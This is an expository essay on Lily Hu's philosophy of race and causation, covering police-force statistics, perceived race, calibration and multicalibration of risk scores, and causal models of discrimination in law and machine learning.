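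In 2020 Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that studies like Fryer's could hide bias, because police records cover only the people whom officers chose to stop. In an invented example, police stop 100 white people for serious reasons and use force on 20 of them. They stop 100 black people for equally serious reasons and use force on 30, and they stop another 200 black people for trivial reasons and use force on 10. If the records do not distinguish serious stops from trivial ones, they show force in 20% of stops of white people and 13% of stops of black people, even though officers used force in 30% of the serious stops of black people and only 20% of the serious stops of white people.

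Johann Gaebler and five colleagues replied that this argument contained a "mathematical error". They said standard methods could still work after biased stops under a weaker condition, which is roughly that the records include every relevant difference between the black and white people who reach the stage under study. They analysed prosecutors' decisions to file charges and found that race had little effect, but conceded that their data probably violated the condition. In a revised version they dropped the phrase "mathematical error" but still called their evidence "moderately robust".

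Hu concluded that mathematics could not settle the dispute. The two sides disagreed about which assumptions were believable, and a person's view of that depends partly on what they already think about policing. She also argued that a result can be so implausible that one should reject the methods behind it. She called this "a completely legitimate inferential move" and compared it to how scientists treated a 2011 study that found evidence of extrasensory perception. She disputed the claim that race has no effect on police shootings, citing an estimate that black men are about 2.5 times as likely as white men to be killed by police.

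Scientists do reason this way, but that figure does not contradict Fryer, who compared people already in encounters with the police. If police stopped black men 2.5 times as often and killed the same share of the people they stopped in each group, both findings would be true. The objection from Knox and his colleagues is more damaging because it concerns the comparison Fryer made. Hu admitted that a person who rejects every unwelcome finding is not really committed to evidence, and that honest people may reach opposite conclusions. She gave no rule for telling justified rejections from stubborn ones.

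### What people perceive when they perceive race

Many researchers try to avoid the question of whether race is a cause by studying perceived race instead. They ask, for example, whether a prosecutor would charge the same person differently after seeing him as black rather than white. If *D* is the race the prosecutor perceives, *X* stands for the other facts in the file, and *Y* is 1 when the prosecutor files charges and 0 otherwise, the average effect is

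$$E\big[\,Y(D=\text{black},\,X=x) - Y(D=\text{white},\,X=x)\,\big]$$

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (Law & Society Review, 2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers rarely say what perceiving race involves. On a thin view, it is just noticing someone's skin colour or ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend a thick view, on which perceiving race also involves beliefs and stereotypes that affect how everything else looks. They draw on critical race theory, a body of legal scholarship about race and power, and on psychology. In one line of psychological research, people more readily saw a push as violent when a black person did it. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as black if he wore low-status clothes.

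They illustrate the thick view with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell. If she has neither, they see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. The onlookers think they have seen different acts, even though the movements are identical.

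A prosecutor may likewise read the same file differently depending on the person's race. If he believes that black people run a higher risk of arrest, a record with no arrests will surprise him more in a black person's file. If a black person's file and a white person's file both list an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, the white arrestee will seem out of place. Making the files alike in one respect makes them different in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore rewrote the formula so that the prosecutor responds to *X* as the record of a black or a white person, rather than to *X* alone.

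This matters for the law because researchers often equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. But they usually adjust for things like criminal record and income. If perceiving race includes having beliefs about those things, the adjustment removes part of the effect they say they are measuring. They may have a good reason to adjust, such as a belief that people with the same record deserve the same treatment, but that is a moral judgement about which effects of race are unfair, and no statistical method can supply it.

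Hu and Kohler-Hausmann returned to the study by Gaebler and his colleagues, who had separated discrimination by prosecutors from earlier discrimination by police. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replied that discrimination by police helped form the beliefs prosecutors bring to a case file. They also considered the opposite result, in which prosecutors charge white people more often than black people with the same record. That would show discrimination against white people only if the same record should count equally for both groups. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take discriminatory policing into account would deny that it should.

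The moral part of this argument is the more convincing, and it does not need the thick view. Even if perceiving race meant only noticing skin colour, someone would still have to decide which differences between two arrestees justify different charges. The psychological evidence is less decisive because it shows only that perceptions of race and behaviour influence each other. One could quickly cause the other without the two being parts of a single perception. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted researchers to state and defend both their account of race and their view of fair treatment, not to stop testing for discrimination empirically.

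### Critics

Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour argued in 2014 that race and sex are causes, and Pearl agrees that a cause need not be something an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept that last point, because their objection is that changing the facts associated with a sex changes the category, not that changing someone's sex is too difficult. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is Race a Cause?*, raises a harder problem by arguing that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause. Someone who says that an employer rejected her because of her race seems to be naming a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can answer that "because" may also introduce a constitutive explanation, but they must then explain how this accounts for one particular rejection.

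In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger points out that many experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, so ordinary causal analysis can handle them. But Weinberger concedes that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and moral questions, which is much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted researchers to admit.

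Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept for the sake of argument that race consists partly of social facts, and still treat it as a cause. They begin with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model with separate variables for "red" and "crimson" violates modularity, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. The solution is to use two models, one for exact shades and one for broad colours, and a rule *τ* that matches each shade to its colour. The broad model is a faithful summary if, for every shade *s*,

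$$P\big(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{shade}=s)\big) = P\big(\text{peck} \mid do(\text{colour}=\tau(s))\big)$$

where *do* means that an experimenter sets the value. All shades of red must therefore have the same effect on the bird.

In the same way, race can belong to a higher-level model, while names, appearance, ancestry and schooling belong to a lower-level one. In a well-known audit study, CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than CVs with black-sounding ones. According to Mossé and colleagues, changing the name reveals an effect of race if it has at least approximately the same result as changing race through its other components.

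They concede that changing an applicant's university from Harvard to Howard, a historically black university, may have a different effect from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". They also concede that facts alone cannot determine which features an experimenter should hold fixed. If a man and a woman both attend a job interview in a skirt, their clothes are the same, but only the man is breaking a convention. Whether the employer owes them the same response is a moral question.

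Mossé and colleagues have answered the claim that a constructivist cannot use causal models at all, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that race meets their condition. The 2024 article gives a reason to doubt that it does. If a name changes how an employer reads the rest of a CV, its effect may differ from one CV to the next. Mossé and colleagues also recast constitutive questions as causal ones. For example, if a child is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*, one can ask what would happen if she were an adult, or what would happen if society had different norms about childhood. They model both questions causally and leave open which kind a theory of discrimination should ask.

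Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, for two reasons. First, to separate the effect of race from that of wealth, researchers need people of every race at each level of wealth. If racism has kept a group out of the richest class, they have nobody from that group to compare at that level. Second, "race" may combine things with different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, includes one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on the mix of the two. "Black" similarly covers both recent Nigerian immigrants and the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose incomes have different histories.

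One might object that researchers should not hold wealth fixed, because it is a result of race. Tolbert replies that differences in wealth also help create and maintain races, which is close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view. But Tolbert's conclusion is about knowledge, and it does not deny that race is a cause. Researchers can still study the effects of race's components, such as wealth or immigration history. The problem of missing comparisons is a matter of degree, since Tolbert grants that there are rich black neighbourhoods and poor white ones. An experimenter who assigns names to CVs at random largely avoids this problem, though she still has to work out what the names convey.

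James Woodward, whose definition of modularity Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quoted in 2020, has since come to agree with them in part. In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) accepts that claims about race as a cause are often unclear and tend to violate modularity. He would replace them with causal studies of specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage racial groups, and he regards causal analysis as central to addressing racial inequality. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann need not object to such studies, since they never proposed giving up modelling, but they would still ask what makes a mechanism racial and when it is unjust.

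## Discrimination, risk scores and causation: the work at Yale

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's work left a practical problem. If race consists partly of social facts such as segregation, a court cannot tell whether a lender discriminated just by checking whether it used race as an input. In her solo articles since then, Hu has asked how anyone could tell, and has argued that moral judgement enters the inquiry earlier than most researchers think.

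### Acting on a correlate of race

Suppose a lender's program isn't given applicants' race but assigns lower scores to people from certain postcodes. In a segregated city, postcode predicts race well, so it is unclear whether the lender is acting on the basis of race. Machine learning makes this question hard to avoid, because a program may combine hundreds of features that each correlate weakly with race.

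Hu addresses this puzzle in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, which began as her 2022 talk in Los Angeles and appeared in the 2024 volume of the Journal of Moral Philosophy. Researchers usually try to separate the causal effects of race and decide which of them amount to discrimination. Hu thinks this approach fails at the start because of its "metaphysical timidity", since nobody can sort the effects of race without first saying what race is.

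Hu calls her own answer thick constructivism. On this view, to be black is to occupy a social position that a society assigns to people because of traits such as skin colour. Certain statistical regularities show what the position is, and in the United States they might include where black people live and how much they own. A decision that relies on those regularities is based on race, because they are part of what race is. The lender is therefore acting on the basis of race, even if nobody at the bank intended it. If black applicants happened to apply more often on Tuesdays one year, a penalty for Tuesday applications would hurt them without being based on race, because the correlation would be accidental.

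This account seems to count too many decisions as acting on the basis of race. There is as much reason to treat wealth as part of a racial position as there is to treat postcode that way, and nearly every lender looks at wealth. A bank that rejects a poor white applicant for lack of savings would then seem to have acted on the basis of race. US law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, and on Hu's account many cases of impact could count as treatment. She could reply that acting on the basis of race is not always wrong, but a court would still have to decide whether the lender did wrong. Much also depends on which correlations help to make up race, a question she and Kohler-Hausmann left open in 2020.

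Hu returns to the subject in "Race, Reasons, and Acting on the Basis of Race (As a Reason)". PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, listed the paper in June 2026 as forthcoming in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy. Hu asks what a person is considering when they consider race, and what it takes to act on that consideration. The second question matters for the poor white applicant because a bank can respond to someone's savings without treating those savings as a fact about race.

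### What a risk score means

Philosophers who defend calibration within groups, such as Brian Hedden, often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, Hu (2024) calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it is false.

In a hypothetical example of the problem, a tool gives 400 people a risk score of 50%. They are split evenly between two racial groups, and each group has as many men as women.

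| | Men who have the outcome | Women who have the outcome | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Group 2 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both groups | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The score is calibrated within both racial groups, but it doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. A man in group 1 has a 50% risk when classed as a member of group 1, 60% when classed as a man, and 70% when classed as both. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and something has to determine which rate applies to a particular person. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem arises for every major theory of probability.

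Hu objects that defenders of the Same Meaning picture assume a reference class without arguing for it. If calibration by race fixes what each person's score means, then race must be the right reference class for everyone scored, and learning someone's age or sex should never change the estimate. Adding "on average" does not help, because defenders still have to say which group to average over. Calibration within every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it. If a tool makes mistakes, one can define a group of just the people it got wrong, and its scores will be miscalibrated for that group.

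Solving the reference class problem would not save this view either. Someone who could find the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly, and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

Hedden says he is concerned with unfairness to people "in virtue of" their group membership, which falls somewhere between unfairness to individuals and unfairness to groups. Hu replies that a program that uses many features does not usually score anyone *as a woman* or *as a black person*. A 35-year-old black woman belongs to many groups, and if her score is inaccurate, one cannot tell from the statistics alone which membership explains the mistake. One can still claim that calibrated scores are fair to groups on average, but Hu thinks this is "cold comfort" to the individuals being scored.

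She makes the same objection to Benjamin Eva, a philosopher who rejects calibration. Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, allows a tool to treat two groups differently only to the extent that they differ in the outcome. This too seems fair to individuals only if the group's rate is the right one to apply to them.

Hu also disputes Eva's case against calibration. In Eva's example, a tool predicts accidents from drivers' credit, giving a risk of 5% to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. Among old drivers, the true rates are 2.5% and 5%, while among young drivers the rate is 3.75% whatever their credit. Eva considers the tool fair because neither age group does worse overall, but Hu considers it unfair to the young because it separates them by credit, which is unrelated to their accident rate. She suspects that people miss this because the invented drivers have only two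 features, whereas a real program would probably have data that predicted young drivers' accidents too. She doesn't want philosophers to give up simple examples, and admits that most of her own argument depends on them.

She also leaves room for other defences of calibration, such as using it to look for problems that are not themselves defined statistically. Her argument still allows one modest claim, that a judge who knows only a person's score and racial group in the table above has no reason to adjust the score for race. But if the judge also learns that the person is a man, race becomes relevant, because the risk is then 70% in one group and 50% in the other. Calibration by race can therefore justify ignoring race only while the judge knows little else about the person.

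Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, are more optimistic. They argue that making predictions about many people at once helps to reduce the reference class problem, though statistics cannot solve it for a single individual. One relevant method is multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018. As *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) explains, the method covers a whole collection *C* of groups, which may overlap. Roughly, for every group *S* in the collection and every score *r*, it requires

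$$\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid \text{score}=r,\; X\in S) - r\,\big| \le \alpha$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurs, *X* is the person, and *α* is a small permitted error. If *C* included the men and women of each racial group, the tool above could no longer give everyone 50%. It would have to score the men in group 1 at about 70% and the women at about 30%.

Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate, but an imperfect tool will still be miscalibrated for some groups, possibly including the one that matters for a given person. She therefore agrees with Roth and Tolbert about the individual case. An agency choosing between two tools still has good reason to prefer the multicalibrated one, though it cannot promise any defendant that the score is right for them.

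Hu also has a moral worry that someone who asks whether a tool is fair to the "average" woman may overlook the women who are worst off, such as those who belong to another disadvantaged group.

### Can causal facts settle what discrimination is?

Most leading philosophical accounts define discrimination in terms of causation. Roughly, an employer discriminates by sex if a person's sex causes their bad treatment in the right way. In "Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question" (Political Philosophy, 2025), Hu argues that attempts to settle whether sex was the cause assume the answer.

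A case the US Supreme Court decided in 2020 illustrates the difficulty. An employer fires a man for being gay. His sex made a difference if he is compared with a woman who is also attracted to men, since she would have kept her job, but not if he is compared with a gay woman, since the employer would have fired her too. The Court used the first comparison. Defending that choice by saying that the employer's rule is really about sex would assume what the comparison was supposed to test.

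The same problem appears in a causal model. Let *M* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let *A* be 1 for someone attracted to men and 0 for someone attracted to women, and let *G* be 1 for someone who is gay. If *F* = 1 means that the employer fires the person, one can write the rule in two ways:

$$F = 1 \text{ exactly when } M = A \qquad \text{or} \qquad F = G$$

Both are correct. Changing *M* while holding *A* fixed changes who loses their job in the first, but *M* does not appear in the second. One modeller may add that being gay depends on a person's sex and whom they are attracted to, which makes sex a cause of the firing again. Another may treat being gay as basic and say that whom someone is attracted to depends on that and on their sex, so sex has no effect on the firing.

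Philosophers of causation know a more general version of this problem. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two throws identically, so any theory applied to it must call both throws causes or neither. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle can single out Suzy's. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2010) that the choice of variables can change the verdict and is to some extent subjective. Philosophers have since looked for a general theory of which models are suitable, or "apt". Hu examines that search in "Making models up" (Philosophy and Phenomenological Research, 2025).

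The rock example gives little support to the view that causation depends on values, because the first model leaves out a relevant fact. The case of the gay employee is harder to dismiss this way, because both modellers can know everything about the employer's rule and still disagree about what to hold fixed.

Hu finds a similar choice in audit studies, experiments with matching job applications that many social scientists regard as the best test for discrimination. Researchers assign names to the CVs at random, so a gap in employers' replies too large to be chance must come from the names. The usual explanation is that the applicants differ only in race, so the study isolates the effect of race.

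In a Harvard talk, Hu (2021) rejected this explanation, as Kohler-Hausmann had. In her view, researchers who call two applicants equal but for race have already judged that any remaining differences shouldn't change the response they get. Suppose Greg and Jamal both captained a university sailing club where almost everyone was white. An employer might reasonably think that Jamal's path there was more unusual. The researchers could instead give each man a hobby typical of his racial group, but then the CVs would no longer match. Calling either pair "equal but for race" assumes that the remaining difference shouldn't matter to the employer.

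A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World frames the question as how to find an applicant's proper counterpart of another race. The simplest proposal is to change only the name. A more elaborate one is to consider first how race affects a person's life, which may mean changing other parts of the CV too.

In "Normative Facts and Causal Structure", Hu uses audit studies to argue, more radically, that where race and sex are concerned, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. Philosophers generally think that causation is independent of what is right or wrong. PhilPeople listed the paper in June 2026 as forthcoming in the Journal of Philosophy.

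A critic could accept most of her account of audit studies and still reject this. Moral views may determine which two applicants researchers compare, but they don't change how many employers reply once the CVs are sent. Psychologists have found that people more readily call something a cause if it breaks a rule, but that may be a fact about how people talk rather than about causation. Hu's argument is more convincing about the step from "the name made a difference" to "race made a difference", because researchers first have to decide what a fair comparison between races is, and they can't settle that by counting replies.

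Hu applied the same reasoning to the law in her talk *Equality, Identity, and Causality*, where she argued that one cannot define disparate treatment in purely causal terms because one must first say what it means to treat two people alike. For example, an employer that bans dreadlocks for all staff treats everyone alike if equal treatment means applying one rule, but perhaps not if it means letting people of every race wear their customary hairstyles.

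Such disagreements can look purely technical in court. In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, an essay from soon after the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Hu imagines two experts estimating the effect of race on sentencing. One wants to compare only people with the same history of parole violations, since violators and non-violators are different kinds of case. The other objects that violations are partly a result of race, so adjusting for them distorts the estimate. The experts disagree about how race works, and a judge who takes their figures as neutral evidence will miss this.

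Hu nevertheless urged people on her side of politics not to abandon statistics, because claims about injustice are partly claims about what happens. She thought statistical methods could add detail to a picture of society but could not supply new moral ideas. She also wrote that what marginalised people report through social movements is "a superior form of empirical evidence". This is plausible for what happens during a police stop, which an officer's form may misdescribe, but less plausible for how often such things happen across a country.

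### What is new about machine learning

Hu has also asked whether machine learning raises any moral problems that older ways of making decisions did not. Her starting point is *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a textbook she calls a landmark. In a talk at the University of Rochester, *What Is New, and What Is Old, in Fairness and Machine Learning*, Hu (2024) argued that looking for what is morally distinctive about these systems can hide a more important point, which is that once an institution has a feasible alternative to its existing procedure, it has to justify the existing procedure too. An article with the same title was forthcoming in the ACM Journal on Responsible Computing in June 2026.

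Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 12% of the applicants who would have repaid, and a program would wrongly reject 8%. Before the program existed, the bank could say that its officers were doing as well as anyone could. Hu argues that the bank now has to justify whatever it does. It may keep its officers because applicants can argue with them and perhaps not with a program, or it may retrain them. She thinks critics of machine learning tend to treat ordinary bureaucracy as if it raised no political questions, and so miss a chance to ask what people owe each other now that more is possible.

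This is a good argument against demanding reasons only from whoever proposes a new system, but it depends on knowing that the alternative is feasible. The bank has no repayment records for people it turned away, so the 8% may be partly guesswork. Such alternatives also predate machine learning. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts, which suggests many institutions have owed this explanation for a long time.

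None of Hu's articles listed on PhilPeople is about catastrophic risk from AI or AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Can people of different races be "otherwise equal"?

Hu's recent talks address a difficulty beneath much of this work. *How Race Makes a Difference* (Hu 2025), which she gave during her week at Stanford, began with two widely held ideas. Most scholars now think that social inequalities help to define race as well as result from it, and most theories of causation hold that a cause makes a difference when conditions are "otherwise equal". To study race as a cause, then, a researcher has to remove the inequalities that make people racially different.

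Suppose a researcher wants to know how race affects health. She compares black and white people with the same income, then also matches them on wealth, schooling and neighbourhood. Each step makes the comparison look fairer, but on the constructivist view it also removes some of what distinguishes the races. If she adjusts for nothing, she cannot separate the effect of race from the effects of other differences between the groups.

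One possible solution is to distinguish a group from its members. A pattern of unequal wealth may help to define a race even if some members are rich, just as attending Mass helps to define Catholics as a group even though some don't attend. A rich black person is still black, so a researcher can compare her with an equally rich white person without contradiction. The distinction is less helpful for comparing whole groups, because a society in which black and white people were equally wealthy, educated and safe might not have races in the present sense.

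Hu returned to the problem at the University of Massachusetts in April 2026. Both times, she said she wanted to resolve it "without giving up on the scientific project of causal inquiry about race".
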